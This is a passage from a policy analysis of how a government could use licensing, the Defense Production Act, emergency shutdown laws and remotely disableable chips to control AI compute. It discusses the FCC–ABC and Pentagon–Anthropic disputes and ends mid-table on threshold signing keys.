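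On 25 November Judge Loren AliKhan blocked the early renewals. She found that ABC was likely to prove retaliation for protected speech and that the FCC's explanation was not credible. Laughing Place's *Judge Blocks FCC's Early Review of ABC Station Licenses* reports her finding that the threat had already changed what ABC broadcast. For example, the network put Kimmel's interview with James Talarico, a Democratic candidate, on YouTube instead of television. No station had lost its licence, but Bleeding Cool's *Judge Sides with ABC in FCC/First Amendment Lawsuit Over Licenses* quotes her as saying that the proceedings alone created "a risk sufficient to chill a broadcaster of ordinary firmness."

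The judge's order is limited and preliminary. ABC's proposed wording was too vague, so she refused to forbid the FCC from making other threats (Holmes, *Judge Deals Blow to FCC's Push for Early Renewal*). The FCC can continue its other investigations, and it said it expected to win in the end.

The injunction came about 210 days after the FCC's order, partly because ABC waited until August to sue. By the table's numbers, a developer facing that delay should yield even if it is certain to win. Seven months is also about how long a tenfold lead in compute might protect a given capability if algorithms improve quickly. ABC's case was also unusually easy to prove, because Trump had made his demand in public the day before the FCC acted. If a president made the same demand in private, a judge would have much less evidence.

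### The case against licensing, and for it

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, objected to licensing in his 2023 essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He argued that the developer of a general-purpose model, like the maker of a computer or a printing press, cannot make it safe for every use. Licensing would therefore limit full access to the strongest models to a few companies and governments, which could retrain them and use them in ways nobody else could. Everyone else would use restricted versions. He thought this power would attract the people most likely to abuse it, so he preferred to regulate harmful uses and leave development open.

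Adam Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, argued that year on more economic grounds that a licensing agency would slow innovation and favour the established companies best able to meet its demands. He wanted new AI systems to be lawful by default, with courts and existing agencies dealing with harms as they appeared. In August 2026 he told Nolan that the Trump administration was concocting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime", and that it was likely to be more arbitrary than anything under Biden.

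The events of 2026 support part of each argument. A few large companies read rules that smaller ones could not, and officials helped decide who used GPT-5.6 first. But Howard expected licensing to burden open development most, while the reported framework exempts open-weight models and explicitly disclaims any restriction on them after release.

The case for licensing is that some harms can't be undone. *Frontier AI Regulation*, the 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues to which Howard was replying, discussed licences as one option for the most capable models. It pointed out that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and that safeguards on a released model may fail. Punishing harmful uses afterwards works badly if a model helps someone release a deadly virus, because a fine can't reverse the deaths and no developer could pay for the damage.

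A delay is worth its cost if it reduces expected losses by more than that amount. Suppose a 30-day review costs a developer $600 million. If it removes a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1 trillion disaster, the expected saving is $1 billion and the review is worthwhile. If the chance is one in ten thousand, the expected saving is only $100 million and the review is not worthwhile. Nobody knows these probabilities well, which is a reason to require tests but also lets officials justify almost any refusal.

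Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Howard's alternative doesn't deal with the irreversible cases. Those cases justify a narrow licence that applies to a few specific dangers and to the step after which nobody can take the model back.

The American framework covers closed models but leaves out open-weight models, for which a licence is most justified because nobody can withdraw them after release. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5, a closed model, within hours because customers used it through the company's own servers. The framework's scope is partly defensible, because a closed model can help someone do irreversible harm before its developer disables it, and an American licence would not bind Chinese developers. Licensing open-weight models would also restrict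 one of the best protections against an entrenched executive, since these models are a check on a government monopoly.

### Which features make a licence easy to abuse

Much of the harm from licensing comes from vague criteria, which give the official a pretext and leave the company unsure of winning in court. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that a mayor's nearly unlimited discretion to refuse permits for newspaper vending racks can frighten publishers into censoring themselves, even if he never abuses it. Courts have yet to settle how far this free-speech protection extends to AI models. Under the reported framework, "national security risk" gives an official about as much freedom as the mayor had. A rule that named the test and the failing score would give much less, although developers might then train their models to pass the test.

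Secrecy makes the vagueness harder to challenge. If the White House approved one company's model in a week and held up a similar model for months, the second company would need to know about the faster approval to prove unequal treatment. Some secrecy is justified, since a published test for hacking skill might teach people how to hack. But that doesn't justify withholding the names of the trusted partners, the number of models reviewed or the reasons for a refusal. Outsiders also have less information because CAISI, the government's testing centre (now CAISSI), has stopped publishing its research. Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026).

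A deadline is the easiest protection to write into law. In the example above, if the developer refused, a 30-day limit on the official's delay would cut its expected loss to $180 million, so it could hold out without going to court. With a 60-day limit, the expected loss would be $360 million and the developer would yield. The bill described in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* would require NSA review within 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension, and allow release if the government missed the deadline. But a deadline only prevents indefinite delay. An official determined to punish a company can still deny approval on the last day, so the criteria and the court still matter. That is why Anthropic's draft bill would make the government ask a federal judge before blocking a model.

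The number of licensees has a less certain effect. Five companies own most of the world's AI compute, so a president can deal with each chief executive personally, and a company that suspects unfair treatment has few others to compare itself with or seek as allies. But these companies can afford years of litigation, which a university or a small developer could not. Lowering the threshold would create more licensees, but it would also give officials power over laboratories and newspapers that now need no permission. A high threshold seems safer on balance, as long as each company above it can see how the government treats the others.

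## Priority orders and compelled supply

A priority order lets the government make a company use its chips on government work ahead of its other customers, whereas a licence requirement lets officials stop the company from using them. With a law that puts its orders first, the government can get computing power without owning a data centre.

In the United States that law is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in September 1950 for the Korean War. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Congress modelled it on the laws that gave Franklin Roosevelt control of the economy during the Second World War. The original Act let the president set wages and prices, ration goods and requisition private property. Bell, in a history written for the US Army, writes that Congress began to limit these powers before the Korean War ended. In 1953 it let four of the Act's seven parts lapse.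 Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, lists the power to requisition property among the powers that lapsed.

### What the Act allows

Title I of the Act still lets the president give government contracts priority over other contracts. This power covers whatever the president "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The Act defines national defence to include energy production, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, so an order need not concern the armed forces.

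A contract under Title I carries a rating that sets its priority under Commerce Department regulations. A supplier must fill a "DO" order before any unrated order, and a "DX" order before either. It has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order. It may refuse if the buyer won't meet its usual terms of sale, or if it doesn't supply the product. It may also refuse if it makes the product only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in two years, which might protect a company that doesn't rent out any of its chips. Wilfully breaking the rules can bring a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The Act excludes employment contracts, so a president who orders a company to supply computing can't also order its engineers to stay.

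Title I also gives the president a much broader power to allocate materials, services and facilities. Under the regulations, officials can make a company reserve capacity for future government orders, direct it to take or stop a particular action, or cap how much of a resource goes to a given use. Such a cap could, for example, limit the chips available for training frontier models. The Pentagon routinely uses rated orders, but the allocation power has been largely untested since the Korean War, according to an analysis published by Mondaq, a website that carries law firms' articles.

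Before using Title I to control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president must find, first, that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence. The president must also find that the government cannot otherwise meet its defence needs without disrupting the civilian market enough to cause "appreciable hardship". A president could easily argue that AI chips are scarce. The second finding is harder to support while the government can rent chips, but the president is the one who makes it. A government lawyer might also argue that the restriction doesn't apply to rented computing, because it covers materials and computing time is a service.

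The Act also lets the government demand information, a power Biden used for his reporting rules. An official who wanted chips could therefore first require cloud companies to say who was using them.

Most of these powers expire unless Congress renews them. They lapsed in October and November 2025, and Congress has since extended them for a few months at a time. It extended them first to 30 January 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025) and then to 30 September. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) then moved the date to 11 December 2026, and ASA's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11* confirms that the bill Congress passed included an extension. Trump signed the bill on 2 September.

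An expiry date is a strong check in principle, because Congress can end an expiring power by doing nothing but needs two-thirds of both houses to repeal a permanent one over a president's veto. In practice, Congress has renewed the Act at least 53 times. The provision that protects suppliers from lawsuits when they obey an order does not expire.

### An order for 40,000 chips

Suppose a cloud provider has 100,000 chips, each equal to an Nvidia H100. An AI developer rents 60,000 of them. Smaller customers, including a university, a newspaper and a company that builds campaign software, rent 25,000. The provider uses 10,000 for its own products, and 5,000 are idle. The government then places a DO order for 40,000 chips for a year.

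The provider rents out chips as a business, so it must accept the order if it can deliver on time and the government agrees to its usual terms. Its idle chips cover 5,000 of the 40,000 ordered. The other 35,000 must come from existing users, and the order doesn't determine which ones.

| User | Chips before the order | If the provider cuts everyone equally | If it protects its largest customer |
|---|---|---|---|
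| Government | 0 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| AI developer | 60,000 | 37,895 | 60,000 |
| Smaller customers | 25,000 | 15,789 | 0 |
| Provider's own products | 10,000 | 6,316 | 0 |
| Idle | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |

At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, the government would pay the provider about $700 million over the year. The provider would lose the rent from the customers it displaced, but it would earn about $88 million from chips that had been idle, so it might have little financial reason to fight the order.

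The government doesn't compensate the displaced customers, and the Act protects the provider if they sue for damages. During the Vietnam War, McDonnell Douglas delivered jets late to Eastern Air Lines, and a jury awarded the airline about $24.5 million. A federal appeals court overturned the verdict in 1976, holding that the Act could excuse delays even when officials had asked only informally for military work to come first.

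The provider can go to court or ask the Commerce Department to adjust the order, though it must normally comply while it waits for the department's answer. The newspaper is in a much weaker position, since it is not a party to the order and may never see it. It could ask Commerce for hardship relief, but the executive would then be judging a complaint about its own order. If it sued the government, it would need evidence that officials had meant to harm it, even though the provider had chosen which customers to drop.

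An abusive president could exploit that choice. An official might mention that the government would like the AI developer to keep its chips, and the provider could infer that it should take them from the campaign software company instead. The paperwork would still show a lawful order at a fair price.

On the assumptions used earlier, 40,000 chips could run between 137,000 and 1.4 million copies of a model, but they are only about 0.2 per cent of the world's AI compute. The government would need about 150 orders of this size to match what the five leading developers were using at the end of 2025. Priority orders are therefore well suited to taking compute from particular companies or building a large AI workforce quickly, but a president who wanted a monopoly would need to use the allocation power or seize compute.

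### Both parties have stretched the Act

Presidents of both parties have used the Act well beyond weapons production. In January 2001 Bill Clinton used it to make gas suppliers keep serving nearly bankrupt California utilities, and George W. Bush continued the policy for about two weeks. The first Trump and Biden administrations both used it against COVID-19. Biden later used it for clean energy technology, over the objections of some members of Congress.

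The R Street Institute's *President Biden's Defense Production Act power grab* objects that earlier Congresses passed special laws when an emergency required them, and that Trump could have asked Congress for authority to speed up ventilator production. Grabow (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *The Defense Production Act*, a history for the libertarian Cato Institute. He calls the Act a "general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention" that presidents of both parties use to subsidise favoured industries under an ever wider definition of national defence.

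Trump's second administration provides more examples. In April 2026 he found that natural gas transmission and liquefied natural gas capacity were essential to national defence, one of a series of determinations that month on energy and grid equipment. In October, less than two weeks before the midterm elections, he made a similar finding for petroleum production and refining. Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026) notes that he also waived some of the Act's requirements so that funding could start sooner. The administration said this would lower fuel prices, but experts doubted it, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026).

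Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported that the latest money was for a pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. Republican support for a project doesn't prove that officials chose it because of that support. But a president who can call fuel prices a defence matter could say the same of almost any large use of AI.

Almost all of these recent examples come from Title III, which lets the president pay companies to expand production. A president can use subsidies to reward friends, but not to take chips from anyone. The examples show that presidents define national defence broadly and that Congress seldom stops them, but they are much weaker evidence that a president would use Title I against an opponent.

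The House Financial Services Committee voted 41–0 in April 2026 for a bill to renew the Act until 2031 and narrow Title I. Under the bill, the president could use priority orders only during a national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. This would rule out some casual uses, but it would do little to restrain a president who wanted to abuse the power, because the president declares national emergencies. By August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate.

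### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic in February 2026. Anthropic had supplied its Claude models to the department since March 2025 and signed a $200 million contract that July. It was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks. According to Anthropic's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the department demanded in September 2025 that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

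Those two uses bear on executive entrenchment because the scenarios in *AI-Enabled Coups* rely on AI surveillance of the population and on weapons that operate without soldiers' consent. A leader planning a coup would therefore want the same two restrictions removed. There is no evidence that the Pentagon wanted Claude for a coup, and the lawful uses it had in mind may have been ordinary.

In late February the Pentagon gave Anthropic a 72-hour ultimatum and threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act to compel the supply of Claude. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company "cannot in good conscience accede". The Pentagon never invoked the act. Instead, on 27 February Trump and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain, calling Claude too risky to use.

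Hours later, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement kept the ban on domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. According to Mondaq's analysis, OpenAI built its protections into its technical systems and arranged for its staff to work alongside the government's, whereas Anthropic wanted a contractual ban. If Altman's description is accurate, the Pentagon may have objected less to the limits than to a supplier's right to enforce them.

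Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. The department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defence work. It relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

The California court acted first, issuing a preliminary injunction on 26 March that is now permanent. On 27 August it set aside the designation under one of the laws, section 3252 of the military code. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this law covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and that Judge Rita Lin held this did not describe a company openly enforcing its contract. She also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain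 risk* (2026), she wrote that officials wanted to make an example of the company for its "arrogance".

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, under which a risk can come from "any person" who might sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that he accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but wrote that the law depends on what the company does, not why. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not reach a contractor's honest enforcement of its restrictions.

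Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the government version of Claude after delivery. The court was satisfied that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the judges had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that could reach every government contractor. Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, supported the request. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the administration opposed it on 18 November. Anthropic has won under one law, but it will remain excluded from defence work under another unless the appeals court reverses itself or the Supreme Court steps in.

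The ruling in Washington came more than 200 days after the designation, and after the deadline for removing Claude had passed. Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. A smaller company would probably have given in to the government.

The reasoning is also a problem for the law-following AI that O'Keefe and colleagues propose. A developer that trained a model to refuse unlawful orders would be building a restriction into it, as Anthropic did. The Pentagon would have to claim that the refused tasks were lawful, but it would do so before any judge had reviewed the claim.

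### Could the Act have forced Anthropic to comply?

No court has decided whether the government can use the Defense Production Act to make a developer change its model. Mondaq's analysis distinguishes an order to sell an existing product from an order to sell it without the controls its maker built in. Anthropic could have argued that it did not supply a version of Claude without those controls, which is a ground for refusing a rated order. It could also have argued that its usage policy was one of its usual terms of sale. Forced retraining might also raise a free-speech question if courts treat a model's trained values as expression.

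The Pentagon would have had a reasonable answer to part of this. Anthropic already sold the government a version of Claude with fewer restrictions than the civilian one. Deleting two clauses from a contract might require no new product if the model would perform the tasks without retraining. An order to retrain the model would be much harder to defend as an order for something Anthropic sells.

The executive could also have put pressure on Anthropic through its cloud providers. Anthropic rents most of its chips, so a rated order to Google or Amazon could have displaced it without mentioning its contract, its model or its opinions. There is no evidence that anyone considered this. Such an order would have been slower than an ultimatum, but it might have been harder to challenge in court, because Judge Lin could rely on public statements about Anthropic's "arrogance" and an order for chips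 need not include any such statements.

### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The Pentagon's case rests on democratic accountability. Voters elect the president, but not Anthropic's executives. Congress funds the armed forces and writes the laws that govern them, and courts can hear complaints. If every supplier could forbid lawful uses of its products, the country's defence would depend on the views of a few executives, who might change their minds during a war. Officials also worried that China's armed forces would accept no such limits.

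Amodei replied that Anthropic accepts that the military makes operational decisions. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* quotes him saying that the two exceptions "relate to high-level usage areas". He also argued on engineering grounds that current models are not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. This resembles a manufacturer refusing to certify a part for a dangerous use, which is not usually a claim to authority over military decisions.

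The accountability argument is strongest where Congress has decided the matter. If Congress had authorised a particular kind of surveillance and the courts had approved it, a supplier's veto would be hard to defend on democratic grounds. But "all lawful uses" lets the executive decide at first what is lawful, often in secret, and there is little law on AI surveillance. The company was therefore resisting only the executive branch.

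A supplier's refusal is also a poor permanent safeguard, because it depends on who runs the company, and a competitor may agree to what the first supplier refused. Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's AI policy before leaving the White House, accepted that the government could stop buying Claude or insist on removing it from the government's supply chain, but he objected to punishing Anthropic beyond that. This distinction seems right, because the government can still get AI from another supplier, and if it could ruin companies for refusing, they would soon stop refusing.

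### Could a president seize the data centres?

In April 1952, with steelworkers about to strike during the Korean War, President Truman ordered Charles Sawyer, his commerce secretary, to seize most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power must come from an act of Congress or the constitution, and that neither allowed this seizure. The Defense Production Act still gave the president requisition power at the time, but Truman had not used it, and his lawyers called its procedures too cumbersome for the crisis.

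Later courts have relied mostly on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential actions by what Congress had said about them:

- When Congress has authorised an action, the president's power is at its greatest, because it includes his own authority and everything Congress can delegate.
- When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president has only his own authority. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the outcome is likely to depend on events.
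- When the action conflicts with the will of Congress, the president's power is at its "lowest ebb". He can rely only on powers that the constitution gives him and that Congress cannot take away.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the last group, because Congress had passed laws on seizing property and Truman had not followed them.

An ordinary rated order for chips would fall in Jackson's first group while the Act is in force. A president who sent troops to take over every large data centre would probably be in the last group, since Congress deliberately let the Act's requisition power lapse. The president might reply that Title I lets him allocate "facilities", and that directing how a data centre is used does not amount to taking it. A court would have to decide whether the order was an allocation or a seizure, with almost no precedent.

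Some seizure powers survive in other laws. The Selective Service Act of 1948 lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses an order for military goods. It covers articles and materials, so the government would have to argue that computing qualifies, but it could make a better case than Truman did for seizing the steel mills. A president might also turn to emergency communications powers. If any of these laws applied, the Constitution would still require the government to pay for what it took.

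Truman lost and gave the mills back at once, although the strike that followed lasted more than seven weeks. The ruling worked because he obeyed it and because steel mills can be returned. Truman held the mills for 55 days. At the speeds assumed earlier, 40,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 36 days, and copying an existing model's parameters would take far less time. A president who lost in court could return every building and keep the copies, unless a judge ordered their deletion and someone could verify it. For data centres, an injunction in the first few days would therefore matter much more than a final victory two months later.

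### Newsprint in Mexico and India

Governments have previously controlled the supply of a material that their critics needed. Mexico created a state company, PIPSA, in 1935 to import and distribute newsprint, after publishers complained about a private paper monopoly. PIPSA sold paper cheaply and on credit, which most newspapers valued. It also gave the ruling party, which held power until 2000, a way to punish the few that defied it. The left-wing magazine *Política* reportedly had trouble getting paper in the 1960s. *Proceso*, founded in 1976 by journalists forced out of the newspaper *Excélsior*, had to find paper elsewhere when PIPSA would not supply it.

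The evidence for these cases comes largely from editors' recollections and later histories, and PIPSA seems to have rarely refused to supply paper. The power to refuse could still have mattered, because an editor who depended on PIPSA's credit had a reason to be careful even without a threat. But the government also controlled newspapers through advertising, bribes and pressure on their owners, so nobody can say how much of editors' caution was due to their dependence on PIPSA. When the government proposed to privatise PIPSA around 1990, publishers resisted because it supplied them with cheap paper, even though it could also cut them off.

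India's restrictions are better documented because they led to a court case. The country had too little foreign currency to import all the newsprint its papers wanted, so the government set quotas. Its policy for 1972–73 also limited newspapers to ten pages and stopped publishers from using their own quotas to start new papers or editions. Officials said the rules would help small papers compete with large ones.

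In *Bennett Coleman & Co. v. Union of India* (1972), the Supreme Court struck down these restrictions by four votes to one. It accepted that the government could ration scarce imports, but held that rules on how a paper used its share controlled newspapers under the guise of controlling newsprint. Justice K. K. Mathew dissented, arguing that spreading a scarce resource more widely could serve free speech. The court ruled on the policy's effect on newspapers, so it did not have to find that the government had punished any of them for criticism. The case shows how rationing can restrict the press even when officials have a respectable reason for it.

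The ruling did not protect the press for long. Indira Gandhi's government declared an emergency in June 1975. That night, officials cut the electricity to newspaper presses in Delhi, and formal censorship followed.

Compute differs from newsprint in ways that partly favour the critic. Newspapers could not appear without paper, but most can still publish without AI. A newspaper soon uses up its paper, whereas chips it owns keep working for years, and it needs only a few to run an open-weight model. A newspaper that rents chips has less protection, since it can lose access to them in a day.

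A government that takes 40,000 chips from its opponents' suppliers can use those chips itself, whereas withholding newsprint weakened a critic without making the government more capable.

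## Emergency shutdown and chips that can be disabled remotely

An executive that can switch off other people's chips could control most of a country's working AI compute while having few chips of its own. Suppose the American government had 200,000 H100-equivalents, about 1 per cent of the world's stock. To match the leading developers, it would have to take over millions more and find engineers to run them. But if it shut down every private AI cluster in the country, it would have the only large one still running on American soil. A shutdown would require only that the operators or their electricity companies obey an order to stop.

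A general shutdown would also hurt the government, because federal agencies rent computing from the same companies as everyone else. A president therefore seems more likely to threaten a shutdown, or to order a brief one or one limited to a few clusters. Losing its rented AI for three days might do a campaign little harm in March but serious harm in the week before an election.

### Emergency laws that might reach data centres

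Three American laws might support a presidential order to close an AI data centre. None of them mentions AI data centres, and no court has decided whether a president can use these laws that way.

| Law | Trigger | What the executive can order | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communications Act, section 706 | War or threat of war (wire); any national emergency (radio) | Closure or government use | Computing may not count as "wire communication" |
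| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Declared emergency over a mainly foreign threat | A ban on using property or making transactions | A foreigner must have an interest in the property |
| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | War or an electricity emergency | Temporary connections and deliveries of power | The law is meant for supplying power |

Section 706 (47 U.S.C. § 606) comes closest to a general off switch. A president who has proclaimed "a state or threat of war" may close any facility for wire communication, remove its equipment or let a government department use it. *No Congressional Approval Needed* (JURIST, 2025) emphasises that the president does not have to ask Congress first. Congress added this power in January 1942, seven weeks after Pearl Harbor. It expires six months after the war or threat ends, or sooner if both houses of Congress vote to end it.

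A government lawyer could argue that a data centre is a wire facility because it sends results to customers over fibre-optic cables. The owner would reply that computing a result is different from transmitting it. The government could avoid this dispute by closing the cables, which are much more clearly wire facilities. The chips would still work, but customers elsewhere could not reach them. Opderbeck, in *Does the Communications Act of 1934 contain a hidden Internet kill switch?*, raised a similar question about the internet, and the courts have not answered it.

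The section provides for payment when the government uses a facility, but not when it closes one, so an owner would probably have to claim compensation under the Constitution. The *Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act*, as described by Rep. Eshoo's office, would have compensated both providers and their customers. It would also have given Congress 48 hours to approve a shutdown and required support from at least a quarter of the minority party in each chamber. Congress did not enact it.

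The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) covers many more kinds of property, but only if a foreign country or citizen has an interest in them. The president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mainly from abroad, and may then "prevent or prohibit" the use of the property. A cluster that an American company owns and rents only to Americans seems to fall outside the law. But large cloud companies have foreign customers, and the government could argue that these customers' contracts give them an interest in the machines. The act also exempts personal communications and the exchange of informational materials. Federal judges relied on those exemptions in 2020 when they blocked President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok.

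In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not let a president impose tariffs. The ruling gives data centres little protection, because the majority found that the powers listed in the act do not include taxation, but the list does include preventing the use of property. Chief Justice Roberts also argued that a president needs clear authority from Congress for very consequential measures, even under an emergency law. An order to close a whole industry's data centres might fail that test, but only two other justices joined this part of his opinion. The other three in the majority thought the argument unnecessary.

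The case also shows how long an emergency measure can last before the courts stop it. Trump raised the total tariff on most Chinese goods to 145 per cent within months, and later exempted products such as beef and coffee. The Supreme Court ruled against the tariffs a little over a year after his first order. Few AI developers could survive that long without computing power, and a president who could grant exemptions would have considerable influence over them.

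Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order temporary connections and deliveries of electricity during a war or a power shortage, without notice or a hearing. It is meant to keep electricity flowing, and nobody has used it to switch off a data centre because of what its computers were doing. But an order to send scarce power elsewhere could shut one down, and officials could easily justify cutting off data centres first because they use so much of it. The owner might keep some machines running on backup generators while it went to court.

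If none of these laws applied, a president who closed data centres anyway would face the same legal problem as Truman did when he seized the steel mills without authorisation from Congress.

### How governments use internet shutdowns

Governments have long used a similar power, shutting down the internet, which also cuts off anyone who rents AI from a distant data centre. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, defines a shutdown as any deliberate disruption of access that lasts more than an hour, including slowing a network until people can't use it and blocking communication platforms. It counts disruptions that stem from the same decision as one shutdown, so a government that cuts the internet throughout one exam season adds only one to the total. A block that lasts for years is counted once each year.

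Using these rules, *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026) counts at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024. Armed conflict led to 125 of the 2025 shutdowns, or 40 per cent. Another 64 were linked to protests or political instability and 12 to elections. Six shutdowns are in both groups, so the two groups together account for 70, or 22 per cent.

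National governments did not impose every shutdown. Myanmar had 95, the most of any country, and groups other than its ruling junta imposed 19 of them. Access Now, which also campaigns against shutdowns, warns that it misses many cases in places where documenting them is dangerous. The Internet Society's separate count is much lower. Mitchell's *Tracking Internet Shutdown, 2019—2025* reports 916 shutdowns over seven years, about 71 per cent of which lasted a day or less. That count followed an audit that, according to the Internet Society (2026), used a new scale to rate how well each case was verified.

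Even a short shutdown can come at a decisive moment. Tanzania's government imposed a five-day national internet blackout during the October 2025 general election, while security forces attacked protesters. Iran's government imposed a near-total blackout during protests in January 2026, according to UN Geneva (2026). Rosson and Anthonio found that, outside India, where the law requires authorities to publish their shutdown orders, authorities publicly acknowledged only a third of the protest-related shutdowns. When they gave a reason, they usually cited national security or public safety.

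A shutdown can also backfire. Nepal's government blocked 26 social media platforms on 4 September 2025, which set off mass protests. It lifted the ban four days later, and the prime minister soon resigned.

The only American case in the 2025 count was TikTok, which went offline for 14 hours in January under a law that the Supreme Court had upheld. Service returned when Trump signalled that he would delay enforcement. He then postponed it repeatedly while American companies, including Oracle, negotiated to take over TikTok's American business. Congress had decided to ban the app, but the president's power to delay the ban gave him influence over who would own it.

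These figures show that many governments that have a shut-off use it against protesters. They are weaker evidence of how often an established democracy would do so, although India, which holds competitive elections, had 65 shutdowns in 2025. They also don't show whether any shutdown changed an election result.

### Permits built into chips

Emergency orders work only if operators, network companies or utilities carry them out. A chip that needs a regularly renewed permit would stop when the permit expired, even if none of them cooperated. Ansari describes a design by the researcher James Petrie in which thousands of small security circuits on each chip control parts the chip needs to run. Each circuit would have fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100.

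Under a scheme called offline licensing, a chip would need permits from a regulator but no constant connection to it. The chip would generate a random number, and the regulator would send back a digitally signed permit for that number and a certain amount of computing. The chip would check the signature against a key built in at the factory. Its allowance would fall as it worked, and at zero its circuits would shut it down. The owner could not reuse an old permit, because each permit would have to match a new random number.

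In Petrie's design, nobody can change the built-in key after manufacture. That stops a smuggler from swapping the key, but it also makes the regulator hard to replace. If Congress lost confidence in the office that signed the permits, it could not reprogram the chips already in use. It would have to make the office hand over its secret signing key, and anyone who had kept a copy could still sign permits.

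Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would put a second processor beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure. This processor would monitor every instruction and data transfer, so it could enforce a specific rule, such as a limit on the size of a training run, without restricting other work. This is much less drastic than switching off the chip, but whoever could change the rule would have nearly as much power as someone who could switch the chip off. Ansari notes that the enclosure also creates a single point of failure, and that nobody has published how much the extra processor would slow the chip. Neither design had a working prototype when Ansari reviewed them in April 2026.

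*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes using such controls in a global "Compute Pause Button" that would temporarily stop anyone from training a model with more than a set amount of compute. Chip tracking and export controls would support the hardware limits, and clusters that exceeded the threshold might shut down automatically or by remote command. The paper recommends a compute threshold over safety tests because tests can miss dangers that nobody has thought of. It also calls for the system to be in place before such models exist, since new hardware takes years to develop.

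A limit on training would leave existing models running, so in principle it would threaten a newspaper or an opposition party much less than a general shut-off. But better algorithms would make any fixed limit outdated, so Al Ramiah and colleagues want regulators to be able to revise it quickly, perhaps on the advice of an expert panel. An executive that controlled the panel could lower the limit until it applied to a rival.

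Engineers have faced this problem before with smart electricity meters. In *Who Controls the Off Switch?* (2010), Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria warned about the remote off switch in the meters that utilities were starting to install in hundreds of millions of homes. The switch was there mainly so that utilities could move customers who didn't pay their bills to prepayment. Anderson and Fuloria pointed out that it also created a strategic weakness, because an attacker who obtained the keys for commands or software updates could cut off a whole country's electricity without attacking a power station. Their suggested defences included shared control, limits on how many meters anyone could switch off at once, and a way for customers to override the switch locally.

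They were mostly worried about outside attackers. An executive that lawfully held the keys would not need to steal them, so better protection against hackers would not prevent it from misusing them. Shared control of the keys could protect against both hackers and misuse by the executive.

### Five keys out of seven

Suppose seven people each hold a signing key, and a chip accepts an instruction only if five of them have signed it. Any three can block an instruction by refusing to sign, because only four signatures remain. More generally, if there are *n* holders and *k* must sign, any *n* − *k* + 1 of them can block an instruction.

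What those three can achieve depends on what the chip does when it receives no instruction.

| Default | To shut chips down | To keep them running |
|---|---|---|
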